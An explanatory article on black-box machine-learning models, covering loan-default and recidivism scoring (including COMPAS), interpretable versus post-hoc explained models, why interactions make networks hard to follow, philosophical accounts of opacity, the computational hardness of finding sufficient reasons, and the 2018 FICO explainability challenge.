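# Black-Box Machine-Learning Models: Why People Cannot Trace How Inputs Combine, and What Trusting Them Requires

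## What is a black-box model, and how is one built from data?

A black-box model is a formula that turns facts about a case into a prediction by steps that people cannot follow. Cynthia Rudin, a Duke University computer scientist and prominent critic of such models, said in the Duke Engineering podcast *Opening the Black Box* (2019) that the formula is either "too complicated for a human to understand" or proprietary, which means that a company hides it. Banks use black boxes to estimate who will repay a loan, American courts and prisons use them to estimate who will be arrested again, and hospitals use them to help read X-rays. Most come from machine learning, in which a computer program fits the formula to records of past cases. A black box may predict very well or very badly, and people disagree about what would justify trusting one when the decision matters.

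### From a table of loans to a prediction

Suppose a bank wants to predict which applicants will default. It starts from a table of loans that it made some years ago, one row per loan. Every column but the last holds a feature, meaning one input variable. The last column holds the label, which is the outcome the bank wants to predict and, for these old loans, already knows. Three invented rows might look like this:

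| Late payments | Debt as a share of yearly income | Defaulted? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | no |
| 2 | 0.5 | yes |
| 1 | 0.2 | no |

A real table has thousands of rows and often dozens of columns. These records and their labels, after any cleaning by the bank, make up the training database.

The bank then chooses a form for the formula and leaves some of the numbers in it open. A simple choice is a weighted sum,

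z = b₀ + b₁ × (late payments) + b₂ × (debt share),

which the function 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) converts into a probability between 0 and 1. Training is the search for good values of the b's. Say the algorithm has reached −3, 0.9 and 2. For the borrower in the top row, z is −2 and the predicted chance of default is 12%. That borrower repaid, so the penalty for the prediction (the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened) is a mere 0.13. Had the borrower defaulted, it would have been 2.13. The algorithm averages this penalty, called the loss, over all the rows, works out which way to move each weight to bring the average down, moves each one a little, and repeats until the average stops falling. After that the formula is finished. If the weights end up where they are now, a new applicant with two late payments and debts of half a year's income gets z = −0.2, a 45% chance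 of default.

A low loss on the training rows is weak evidence that a model will predict new cases well, because a flexible enough formula can memorise those rows. Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, give the example of predicting a house's price by looking up the most similar house already sold. This method is perfect for every house in the database but may be poor for the next one on the market. Statisticians call this overfitting. Modellers guard against it by adding a penalty for complexity to the loss, and they check for it by measuring the model's error on a test set, a portion of the rows not used in training. That error estimates the model's error on new cases.

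How good the estimate is depends on the number of test rows, n. For a finished model, a special case of a bound that Rudin and Carlson state holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

true error ≤ test error + √( log(1/δ) / 2n ).

With 2,000 test loans and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.027. If a model errs on 10% of the test loans, it therefore errs, with 95% confidence, on no more than 12.7% of loans in general. The calculation does not use the model's inner workings, so it applies to any model, including a black box. It assumes that the test rows and the future cases are independent draws from the same population.

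In practice that assumption usually fails to some degree. A test set that the bank takes from its own table comes from the same branches and the same economic period, and reflects the same clerks' habits of recording late payments. Applicants the bank turned down are missing from both the training rows and the test rows. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases used to build a model and the cases people use it on, and the bound above does not account for it. Rudin and Carlson acknowledge that training data almost never come from exactly the population of interest, but add that models typically work anyway as long as the gap is not too large. A test set from the original source cannot measure that gap, so a bank that expands into another country, or a hospital that buys a model built elsewhere, needs test cases from the new setting.

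Error rates also depend on where the bank draws the line between "lend" and "refuse". The AUC ("area under the curve") is a common measure that doesn't require choosing a line. It is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case (here, a defaulter) above a random negative one. In a test on five loans, for example, the two that defaulted had predicted risks of 0.60 and 0.25, and the three that borrowers repaid had 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10. The defaulter has the higher score in five of the six possible defaulter-repayer pairs, all except 0.25 against 0.40, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all five would leave it unchanged. A high AUC therefore doesn't show that about 40% of loans with a predicted risk of 40% will default.

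### Four kinds of model

The weighted sum above is a logistic regression, the oldest and simplest of the models covered here. It has one weight per feature, so an extra late payment changes z by the same amount regardless of the applicant's other features.

A decision tree is a set of nested if-then tests. Rudin and Carlson show one that predicts arrest within two years. It puts anyone with more than three prior crimes in the "arrest" group and anyone else aged 26 or over in the "no arrest" group, then sorts the rest with further tests on prior and juvenile crimes. The classical algorithm for building a tree picks the feature that best predicts the outcome, splits the rows of data on it, and repeats this within each part.

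A boosted-tree model is a weighted sum of many decision trees. At each step, the algorithm adds or reweights trees to reduce the remaining error. The prediction comes from the whole sum, so no single tree determines it.

In a neural network, the first layer computes many weighted sums of the features and applies a simple nonlinear function to each, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The next layer does the same to the first layer's results, and so on, until a final step, much like logistic regression, produces the prediction. Modern networks have millions of these weights, and the largest have far more.

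A person can understand a logistic regression with five features, or a small decision tree, by reading it on a sheet of paper. People can't follow hundreds of trees added together, because of how the features combine. Size matters as well as the type of model, so a single tree with 200 conditions is no easier to follow.

### Too complicated, or secret

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of black box: models too complicated for any human to comprehend, of which deep neural networks are the usual example, and proprietary models. A model can be both. If the makers of a complicated model publish it, anyone can at least see which variables it uses and what form its formula has, and can study it in parts. Outsiders may not even be able to enter a case and see the result when a company keeps its model secret, however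 simple the model is. Rudin adds that a company that wants to protect its formula has a reason to make it more complicated, because rivals could easily reverse-engineer one with few terms.

A model can be secret from some people and not others, whereas its complexity is the same for everyone. In a summer 2021 exercise run by the French banking supervisor, four lenders each built a model of loan default, and teams of outside analysts had to explain how the models behaved. According to ACPR (2024), the supervisor's own report, the analysts could access the models only as black boxes. The lenders, who had designed and trained the models, did not face this restriction.

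### COMPAS

The best-known secret model is COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Its main scores rate a person's risk of recidivism, or committing another crime. The American company Northpointe, now called equivant, first developed it in 1998. Hundreds of US jurisdictions use it for pretrial, sentencing and prison decisions, according to *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (Severson, 2026).

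COMPAS starts from a questionnaire of 137 items. Software condenses groups of answers into subscales and then adds the subscales up. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, reproduce the company's equation for the violent-crime score, which amounts to this:

score = − w₁ × (age) − w₂ × (age at first arrest) + w₃ × (history of violence) + w₄ × (vocation and education) + w₅ × (history of noncompliance).

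The company does not disclose the weights. It then converts the raw score into a rank from 1 to 10 against a comparison group of other offenders, which each agency selects. According to Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), a 4 means that about 60% of the comparison group looks riskier. The rank a judge sees is therefore relative, and a different comparison group could change it even if nothing about the defendant changed.

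Critics, including Rudin, have often written that COMPAS has more than 130 inputs. The company, equivant, disputes this in its *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to a critical 2018 article. It says that most of the 137 items measure needs rather than risk and that the risk assessment has "six inputs only". The two counts are closer than they sound because several of those six inputs are subscales that each combine multiple answers. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) later accepted, in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, that the violent-crime score uses at most 26 of the 137 items.

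So COMPAS is secret but not especially complicated. Rudin wrote in 2018 that experts had designed it from surveys and domain knowledge, without any standard machine-learning algorithm, and that its documentation suggested people could understand it if the company published it. The company has since described it as logistic regression on a small set of transformed features. If that is right, experts chose what to measure and a routine statistical fit probably supplied the weights. That would qualify Rudin's account of how COMPAS was designed but support the claim that people could understand it.

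The equation in the COMPAS documentation seems to differ slightly from the one in the software. Rudin and colleagues inferred this from records in Broward County, Florida. People with nothing on their record except their current arrest should have the lowest possible score for their age, because only age contributes to it. On a plot of raw scores against age, these people form the bottom edge, which would be a straight line if the published equation were exact. But the general recidivism score along this edge fell by about 0.056 per year of age up to 33, and by only 0.021 per year after 50. The inference depends on assumptions that nobody outside the company can confirm, such as that no subscale ever lowers a score. Still, the company came close to conceding the point in its reply, which called the equation an informal description for practitioners and said that transformations of the variables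 were beyond the guide's scope. The company also said that every agency using COMPAS has full access to the variables and the scoring logic. Rudin and colleagues answered that this access does not extend to the person being scored.

The company equivant cites an AUC of 0.70 as the increasingly accepted standard of accuracy for tools like COMPAS. Whether a much simpler formula does as well is a separate question. Severson's draft evaluation for a jail in New Mexico shows why a single validation of COMPAS is not enough. The jail uses the tool to predict misconduct in custody, and equivant had tested it there in 2020. Since then, pretrial detention policies had changed and felonies had become a larger share of bookings, so Severson tested it again on bookings from 2021 to 2024. Severson notes that risk tools often predict less well in new settings than in their first validation.

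### Interpretable models and explanations added afterwards

The makers of an interpretable model constrain its form so that a person can follow how it reaches each prediction. The right constraint depends on the field, and Rudin doubts that an all-purpose definition of interpretability is possible. For tabular data (rows and columns in which each feature has its own meaning, unlike the pixels of a photograph), the constraint is often to use very few features, since people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. It can also be a rule such as "more late payments never lower the predicted risk", which makes the model more interpretable but still leaves much of it hard to read, so interpretability is a matter of degree.

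The method that finds a model can be as elaborate as one likes. Rudin and colleagues give an example of a model found by a sophisticated search algorithm. It predicts arrest if the person is a man of 19 or 20, or is 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors; otherwise it predicts no arrest. Northpointe had objected that such an algorithm is neither simple nor interpretable. Rudin and colleagues replied that the algorithm only produces the model, and judges and defendants have to read the model. This seems right, though it leaves open whether the search had good data.

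The alternative is to build a black box and then use a separate method to explain its predictions, which is called post-hoc explanation. For the bank's model, the explanation might be that people who have fallen behind on their current credit are more likely to default. An interpretable model's calculation is itself the explanation, whereas a post-hoc explanation approximates a hidden calculation, so its accuracy has to be checked. Entrants in a 2018 contest used both approaches on the same set of credit records from the scoring company FICO. According to Rudin's statement on the US Senate's website, the organisers told entrants to create a black box for predicting default and then explain it. Rudin's team broke the rules by submitting a model that needed no separate explanation.

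Authors do not use these terms consistently. Many treat "interpretable" and "explainable" as synonyms, but Rudin reserves "explainable" for black boxes with an explanation attached, and would rather call most such explanations "summaries of predictions". *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI* (Sankaran, 2024) makes a similar distinction but calls readable models "glass box". Garrett and Rudin (2024), writing in a law review, describe black-box AI as "designed to be non-interpretable", which emphasizes both complexity and the designer's choice. "Transparent" causes the most confusion because it can mean either published or readable. If a company released every weight of a large neural network, the network would be transparent in the first sense, but people still could not follow its predictions.

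## Why can people not trace how the inputs combine?

A network with two units is enough to show how people can read every number in a model and still not understand it:

score = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

The ReLU function replaces negative values with zero and leaves other values unchanged. Suppose a lender uses the score to look for fraud. The input x₁ is the income an applicant states, and x₂ is the income on the applicant's tax return, both in tens of thousands of dollars. Every weight is 1 or −1, and most people could do the arithmetic in their heads.

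The effect of stated income (x₁) on the score depends on the income shown on the tax return (x₂). If the tax return shows 2, raising x₁ from 0 to 1 lowers the score from 2 to 1, because the first unit's output stays at 0 and the second's falls from 2 to 1. Raising x₁ from 3 to 4 raises the score from 1 to 2. When x₂ is fixed at 2, a single curve describes the effect of x₁, falling to zero at x₁ = 2 and rising afterwards, but the curve's low point moves with x₂. If the tax return shows 0, raising x₁ from 0 to 1 raises the score from 0 to 1. The same change in stated income can therefore lower one applicant's score and raise another's.

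This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. The weighted sum in the bank's logistic regression had no interactions, so an extra late payment added 0.9 to z for everybody. Averaging a feature's effects doesn't solve the problem. With x₂ = 2, raising x₁ from 0 to 4 in steps of one changes the score by −1, −1, +1 and +1. The average change is zero, although the score depends on x₁ everywhere.

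People can understand this particular network because it simply computes the size of the gap between the two incomes. Anyone who notices this no longer needs to follow the individual units. But people have to work out this description themselves, because it isn't written in the weights, and a larger network may have no description short enough to be useful.

### How fast the combinations multiply

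Twenty-three features form 253 pairs, 1,771 triples, and about 8.4 million subsets in all. Most models use only some of these possible interactions. In a boosted-tree model whose trees apply at most three tests in a row, each interaction can involve at most three features. A neural network has no such limit, since even one ReLU unit that takes in all 23 features can make them all interact.

Adding units can also multiply the number of weighted sums a network uses. Each ReLU unit is either off, when its sum is negative and it outputs zero, or on, when it outputs the sum unchanged. For any fixed set of units that are on, the whole network reduces to an ordinary weighted sum. The two-unit network computes x₁ − x₂ for some inputs and x₂ − x₁ for the others. A network with 100 units can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ on-off patterns, about 10³⁰, each with its own weighted sum.

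That figure is an upper limit, and many patterns cannot occur. The two units in the fraud score, for instance, are never both on. For 100 units in a single layer above 23 features, a standard result in geometry lowers the limit to about 3.5 × 10²². A computer checking a billion patterns a second would need about a million years to go through that many. A bank with 10,000 applicants will see at most 10,000 of these patterns, but the next applicant may produce one that nobody has looked at.

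### Stand-ins, nameless features and shared units

Features in real tables also overlap. Suppose total debt and monthly repayments are identical after rescaling in all of a bank's past records. Weights of 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 5 and −3 then give the same prediction for every past loan, so the records cannot show which pair is right. A reader who saw the third pair would conclude that high repayments make default less likely. The predictions differ only for applicants whose two rescaled values differ. Exact copies are rare, but strongly correlated features also leave the weights poorly determined.

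In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Zachary Lipton describes a model of flu risk in which the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immunodeficiency. If those features are missing and vulnerable people get vaccinated more often, vaccination partly stands in for vulnerability. This happens in simple weighted sums as well as in neural networks, so correlated features alone don't make a model a black box. In a model with five named features, a reader can at least ask which ones might be standing in for something else.

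People often have no names for what the units inside a neural network compute. They can label the units of the fraud score "overstated income" and "understated income" after the fact, but a unit in a trained credit network is more likely to compute something like 0.8 × (late payments) − 0.3 × (age of oldest account) and so on for 23 terms, and the next layer mixes a hundred such results. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, whether or not people have a word for the resulting combination. With photographs, even the inputs are hard to interpret, since a single pixel means nothing by itself.

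One unit can also represent several concepts. For example, a network might represent three concepts with two units, with A as (1, 0), B as (0, 1) and C as (1, 1). This works well if A and B rarely occur together, because together they would look exactly like C. But the first unit is active for both A and C, so anyone who labels it "A" after seeing a few examples will misread it when C occurs. Such units, which researchers call polysemantic, are a main obstacle to reverse-engineering large networks.

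### How much a person can hold in mind

Rudin's advice to use very few features rests on the claim that people can keep about seven things in mind, which goes back to a 1956 paper by the psychologist George Miller. Nelson Cowan argued in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001) that Miller had meant seven as a rough estimate and a rhetorical device, and that the true limit averages about four chunks. A chunk is whatever a person stores as one unit, so a loan officer who thinks of "thin credit file" as a single idea can hold several features in one chunk. Experimenters find the limit of four when they prevent people from rehearsing or grouping the items.

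Psychologists still disagree about what limits working memory. According to *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity*, some think it has about four slots, while others think it is a shared resource that can be spread over any number of items, with each remembered less precisely as more are added. The difference has little practical importance for someone reading a model.

Working out how four items act on one another is harder than remembering them. Graeme Halford and colleagues tested the harder task in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). They showed bar graphs of invented findings to 30 academics and graduate students who had experience of reading this kind of data, and asked them to complete a verbal description of each graph. In a two-way interaction, the preference for fresh over frozen cakes might be stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake.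 Each further variable makes that difference depend on one more thing. Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions. At the four-way level, participants made comments such as "Everything fell apart and I had to go back" (University of Queensland, 2005). On a five-way interaction, they did no better than chance.

The experimenters had chosen problems that people couldn't easily split into parts, and an analyst with software and more time would do better. But the participants were practised at reading graphs, and each variable had only two values. The result also helps explain why a decision tree is easier to read than its interactions would suggest. Four tests in a row can form a four-way interaction, but a reader who follows one applicant takes the tests one at a time and can ignore the other branches.

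### What counts as opaque?

Philosophers wrote about opaque computations before machine learning became the standard example. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) defines a process as "epistemically opaque" to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly those that matter for justifying the result. The process is essentially opaque to the person if their nature makes such knowledge impossible. On this definition, a model can be opaque to the French supervisor's analysts and less so to the lender who built it, whereas a simulation with billions of steps is essentially opaque to every human.

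The definition leaves open what counts as relevant, which makes it hard to apply to a published neural network. If the relevant elements are the separate weights and calculations, a person can look up any of them but can't take in all of them. If they include the reason this combination of weights predicts default, looking things up may not help. Later philosophers have also softened the definition's yes-or-no form. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that opacity comes in degrees, and Beisbart measures it by how hard it is for humans to know and understand why a method produces its outcomes. A graded view fits the two-unit network better, since that network is slightly opaque until someone notices the gap.

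Jenna Burrell's *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016) identifies three sources of opacity. Companies and states may keep a model secret, the people it affects may lack the technical training to read it, or its optimization over a great many dimensions may not match the way people reason. Disclosure addresses secrecy and education addresses the lack of training, but neither does much about the mismatch, which is a problem even for experts who have the full code.

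Lipton distinguishes three kinds of model transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training method, for example whether one can prove that it reaches a unique solution. Lipton concludes that neither linear models nor decision trees are inherently interpretable, and that a deep tree or a weighted sum with very many features may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Simulatability can refer to a single prediction or to the whole model. A person can easily reproduce one prediction from a balanced tree with 200 conditions, because each applicant goes through at most eight tests, but will struggle to keep the whole tree in mind.

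Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, objects that being able to follow one path from input to output doesn't make a whole model transparent. Anyone may be able to trace the path that immediately produces an error message, even if the rest of the program is incomprehensible. Creel also rejects Humphreys's emphasis on speed. Every modern computer runs too fast for people to follow, but they can examine the code and the logs afterwards. That isn't enough when checking all the steps would take longer than a lifetime, or when people can check each step but can't see how the steps together produce the result.

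Creel therefore distinguishes three kinds of knowledge. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, with particular hardware and data. A person can have one kind without another. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the detectors of a telescope on a balloon, and reading the program would not reveal this. For a neural network with known weights, an observer can trace every unit's response to a new image and still not know how the learned algorithm arrives at the classification. This observer lacks functional transparency, which the sentence about the gap provides in the case of the fraud score.

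Of these accounts, Creel's best describes what is missing when nothing about a model is secret. Lipton's simulatability is easier to test, because one can give people a model and time them as they work through it. But a person could pass that test on the two-unit network by doing the arithmetic, without noticing that the network measures a gap.

### How hard is it to compute a reason?

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) measures interpretability by how much work a computer needs to answer a "why" question about a prediction, rather than by what people can grasp. One kind of answer is a sufficient reason, a set of the case's feature values that fixes the prediction whatever the other features are. In Rudin and Carlson's arrest tree, "more than three prior crimes" is a sufficient reason for predicting arrest, because the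 person's age and juvenile record then make no difference. If the two inputs of the fraud score can only be 0 or 1, the network outputs 1 exactly when they differ, so no single input is ever a sufficient reason.

Shorter reasons are more useful, so people naturally ask for the shortest one. In a weighted sum, it is easy to find. Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose risk factors add up to 6 or more, and an applicant has all four factors, which weigh 5, 3, 1 and 1. The heaviest factor alone guarantees a total of only 5, but the two heaviest guarantee 8, so those two are a shortest sufficient reason. A computer can find them by ranking the factors by weight and adding them in order until the total reaches 6.

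Finding the smallest sufficient reason is harder for decision trees. Suppose a tree approves anyone with a guarantor, and also anyone with both a steady job and no late payments. For an applicant with all three, the guarantor alone is a sufficient reason, and so are the job and payment record together. A computer can start with the full list of features and delete them one at a time, as long as the remaining ones still settle the prediction. Each check is quick on a tree, and the final reason contains nothing superfluous. But if the computer deletes the guarantor first, it ends with the longer reason. Barceló and colleagues proved that finding the smallest reason is NP-complete for decision trees. No known method is fast on every tree, and none exists if P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe.

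For a neural network, even the check is hard, because a computer may have to try every combination of values for the features left free. The table gives the results of Barceló and colleagues for yes-or-no features. "Fast" means the computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size.

| Question about one case | Weighted sum | Decision tree | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| How few features must change to flip the prediction? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
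| Is this set of features a sufficient reason? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? | fast | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some features fixed, how many cases get a "yes"? | #P-complete | fast | #P-complete |

The class coNP is the counterpart of NP for problems in which the computer must rule out every counterexample. The class Σ₂ᵖ contains problems believed to stay hard even for a computer that could solve NP problems instantly, and #P covers counting the solutions to NP problems. Networks are never easier than the other two models, which agrees with the common opinion. Neither weighted sums nor trees are easier overall, since each is easier on one of the four questions. Barceló and colleagues also found some evidence that depth matters. Under standard assumptions and a limit on the precision of the weights, flipping the prediction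 is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6.

For decision trees, finding a set of features that settles the prediction with, say, 70% probability is harder than finding one that settles it with certainty. Suppose a lender refuses only applicants who have defaulted before and have no guarantor, and that each of these facts is true of half the applicants, independently. An applicant with a past default and a guarantor gets the loan. With no features fixed, the chance of a loan is 75%, but fixing the past default lowers it to 50%. Because adding a feature can lower the probability, deleting features one at a time no longer reliably works. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) proves that even a probabilistic reason with no superfluous features is hard to find for trees in general, although fast methods exist for some restricted kinds of tree.

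Finding a reason close to the smallest is hard too. *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023) shows that it is NP-hard to distinguish trees with a very small and very good probabilistic reason from trees where every mildly good reason includes almost all the features. For ReLU networks with n features, *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves that it is hard even to find a strict reason whose size is within a factor of about √n of the smallest. According to *ExplAIner* (2026), it is also hard to check whether a given reason for a tree's prediction is the smallest.

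Short explanations can be hard to compute even when a model is easy to read. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) show in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* that some explanations are harder to compute for decision sets (unordered collections of if-then rules) than for decision trees, even though decision sets look simpler. They also look for conditions that make the hard problems manageable, such as a short explanation or a model with few rules.

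In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) address an easier question by asking which features settle a model's predictions on average over a whole dataset. In the example of the guarantor, knowing whether someone has defaulted weakens the reason for one applicant, but averaged over all applicants it raises the chance of a matching prediction from 62.5% to 75%. They prove that adding a feature never lowers this average. Deleting features one at a time therefore works again, and it quickly finds a reason with no superfluous features for any model, including a neural network. However, this reason describes the model's general behaviour on that dataset and may not tell a refused applicant why the model refused them.

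These results describe the worst case, and they matter less for a small table. With 23 yes-or-no features, a computer can try all 8.4 million subsets on a decision tree. For larger models, the worst cases may also be rare in practice. *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (2026) describes a way to turn random forests, which combine the votes of many trees, into logical circuits that a computer can use to work out reasons for decisions. It reports tests on forests built from a wide range of datasets. Barceló and colleagues say that they don't offer the definitive notion of interpretability. Even if a computer finds the smallest sufficient reason in a second, that reason might contain 15 features, far more than anyone can hold in mind.

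### "A complex box"

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said of these systems in testimony reproduced on openparliament.ca, "It's not a black box. It's a complex box." His point was that people can look at every number the system computes. They also know what objective it was built to optimize and can measure how often it errs on new cases. Humans design how such a system learns, but finding out what it has learned takes much more effort.

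Bengio is right for anyone who holds the weights, and this changes what people should ask for. Publishing the formula would probably be enough for COMPAS, but publishing the weights of a large neural network would only let outside experts start studying it. A proprietary network is still a black box to outsiders who can't see its weights.

Bengio also said that for a particular decision it is "very easy" to find out which inputs were most relevant and how they influenced the answer. This is true if relevance means how much a tiny change in each input would move the output, which a computer can quickly work out even for a large network. In the fraud score with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 2, a small rise in stated income lowers the score and an equal rise in taxed income raises it by the same amount. At x₁ = 3 both effects are reversed, so the answer holds only near the case in question. If "most relevant"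 instead means the smallest set of inputs that settles the decision, finding that set is one of the hardest problems in the table above. Shapley values are a third measure of relevance, which averages a feature's contribution over all the subsets it could join. Two analysts with the same weights and the same applicant can therefore name different inputs as the most relevant without either making an arithmetic mistake.

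## What do Rudin and Radin say that trusting a black box involves?

In a 2019 essay for the *Harvard Data Science Review*, Cynthia Rudin and Joanna Radin, a historian of medicine at Yale, argued that people who rely on a model without being able to follow how it combines its inputs are trusting both its equations and the entire database it was built from. The essay grew out of the 2018 Explainable Machine Learning Challenge, where Rudin's team at Duke submitted a model that needed no separate explanation.

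### The contest and its data

FICO (2018) announced the challenge in April 2018, with partners including Berkeley, Oxford, Imperial College and MIT. It gave entrants about 10,000 anonymised applications for home-equity lines of credit, which let homeowners borrow against the value of their house. Each application had 23 features from credit-bureau records, such as the average age of the applicant's accounts. A borrower counted as having defaulted if they fell at least 90 days behind within the first 24 months.

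About half the people in the table defaulted. According to *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021), the Duke team's full account of its work, everyone in the table had been pre-screened as at risk of default, and the data did not include the screening rule. Outsiders therefore could not tell exactly which borrowers the table represented.

Accounts of the competition's instructions differ. In the abstract of their essay in We Count's *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI*, Rudin and Radin say that the goal was to build and explain a black box and that one team "did not follow the rules". That team's competition paper, *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018), describes a less strict request. FICO wanted an explainable model, with explanations of the whole model and of single predictions,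 but did not necessarily ask for a model that people could read throughout. On that account, the team did more than the guidelines required and hardly broke them. However, the vast majority of entrants did build a black box and explain it.

Chen and colleagues at Duke did not build a black box because all 23 features already meant something to a person. They expected most algorithms to perform about equally well on data like that, so they saw nothing to gain from an unreadable one. They also wondered whether they had served FICO's customers better than they had served FICO, which might prefer to keep its formula secret.

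### Ten small scores and a final one

The Duke model splits the 23 features into ten groups of one to four, called subscales. One subscale covers late payments, for example, and another covers the length of the credit history. Each subscale is a small model that estimates the chance of default from only its own features.

The simplest subscale uses a single feature, the "external risk estimate", in which a higher number means a lower risk. An applicant gets 0.782 points for an estimate below 64, another 0.748 if it is below 71, another 0.595 if it is below 76 and another 0.768 if it is below 81. Everyone whose estimate isn't missing also gets −1.094. The points add up like this:

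| External risk estimate | Points |
|---|---|
| below 64 | 1.799 |
| 64 to 70 | 1.017 |
| 71 to 75 | 0.269 |
| 76 to 80 | −0.326 |
| 81 or more | −1.094 |

The training procedure does not allow negative points for any of the four thresholds, so a better estimate can never raise the predicted risk. The subscale then adds a constant to the points and converts the total to a probability with the same function that the bank's logistic regression used. For an applicant in the top row, the result is an 81.9% chance of default.

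The final score combines the ten subscale probabilities, r₁ to r₁₀, in a weighted sum,

z = b + α₁r₁ + α₂r₂ + … + α₁₀r₁₀,

and the same function turns z into the model's prediction. None of the α's can be negative either. One demonstration applicant had a predicted risk of 95.2%. Late payments added 1.973 to this applicant's z and the length of the credit history added 1.947, more than any other subscale.

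In this design, a feature's effect on z can depend only on the other features in its subscale, and there are at most three of those. A reader can therefore study the model in ten pieces. The whole model is still much more than anyone can hold in mind at once. The Duke team accepts that such models are not easy to calculate by hand, so it provided an interactive display that shows every step.

The team also produced short rules to summarise the predictions. One rule covers 700 people in the table who had an external risk estimate of 63 or less and were using at least 73% of their revolving credit. The model predicts a high risk for all of them. The team's algorithm checks the rule only against the recorded cases, so the two conditions are not guaranteed to be sufficient for a high-risk prediction. A new applicant could meet both and still get a low-risk prediction.

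### How accurate was it?

*A Holistic Approach* compares the model with others by splitting the data into ten parts, testing on each part after training on the other nine, and averaging the results. The team ran the other methods twice, once on FICO's original features and once on features the team had recoded with thresholds, as in the example above. The table gives accuracy (the share of correct predictions), followed by AUC.

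| Model | Recoded features | Original features |
|---|---|---|
| Duke's two-layer model | 73.8%, 0.806 | – |
| Logistic regression | 73.1%, 0.801 | 69.9%, 0.771 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 73.2%, 0.800 | 70.9%, 0.782 |
| Neural network, two layers | 73.1%, 0.800 | 68.4%, 0.750 |
| Random forest | 69.7%, 0.757 | 67.9%, 0.744 |

The Duke model made six more correct predictions per thousand applicants than XGBoost. It is sensible to treat them as tied, because each model's accuracy varied by about two percentage points from one part of the table to another, and the team does not list XGBoost among the methods it beat by a statistically significant margin. Recoding the features raised XGBoost's AUC by 0.018, three times the gap between the two models. The team also ran all the rival methods itself, and a specialist in boosted trees might have got better results from them.

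The team needed only a tie to support its claim that a readable model performed no worse on these data. The tie doesn't show that readable models never perform worse. In Skeptric's *Interpretable models with Cynthia Rudin* (2020), a blogger who otherwise found the essay useful called it hyperbolic for claiming that interpretable models always work as well as black boxes. The competition paper more cautiously suggested that "perhaps" many other applications in finance don't need a black box, and called the answer unclear.

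### Who won, and for what

A team from IBM Research won first prize. According to FICO, the team scored highest in a test that measured how useful the explanations were to a data scientist who could not see the model's prediction, and how long the explanations took to read. NYU Tandon's *Summer Undergraduate Research Students Score Big in the FICO Challenge* describes the second-place entry, by the undergraduates Oscar Gomez and Steffen Holter. Duke received a separate FICO Recognition Award.

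The Duke team later explained that the judges in the main evaluation received partial explanations for four applicants and had to predict each model's output for them. The judges could not use the visualisation tools that entrants had built or measure fidelity, which is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. An explanation that was quick to read but described its model inaccurately could therefore have scored well. FICO's own staff carried out a second evaluation and ranked Duke first. The team took the award as a sign that FICO preferred a readable model to a black box when it had the choice, which is plausible but hard to confirm because the team never learned the criteria.

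Duke was probably not the only team with a readable model. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* discusses a solution by Sanjeeb Dash, Oktay Günlük and Dennis Wei of IBM that consists of a few if-then rules. The Duke team objects that these rules ignore most of an applicant's credit history and give only a yes or no. It puts their accuracy at 71.1% and their AUC at 0.621. That AUC is oddly low, because a yes-or-no rule that is right 71% of the time should have an AUC of about 0.71 when half the people in the table default and ties count as half. The team's scoring method may explain the gap, so accuracy is the safer comparison.

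A FICO vice president said the winners had shown that "complex machine learning algorithms can also be explainable", whereas Rudin and Radin asked why anyone had used complex ones.

### From one prediction to the whole database

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models*, Rudin also makes the essay's argument about trust, using radiology and the monitoring of hospital patients as examples. Rudin writes that anyone who relies on such a system also relies on "the full database" behind it, on how people processed the records, and on the records having no important gaps.

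A doctor who receives a prediction from a black box can't check how the model arrived at it, so the doctor's confidence has to come from how often the model's predictions have been right. That record depends on the training data, which determined the formula, and the test data, which produced the error rate. A doctor who relies on the prediction therefore relies on the formula and on both sets of data.

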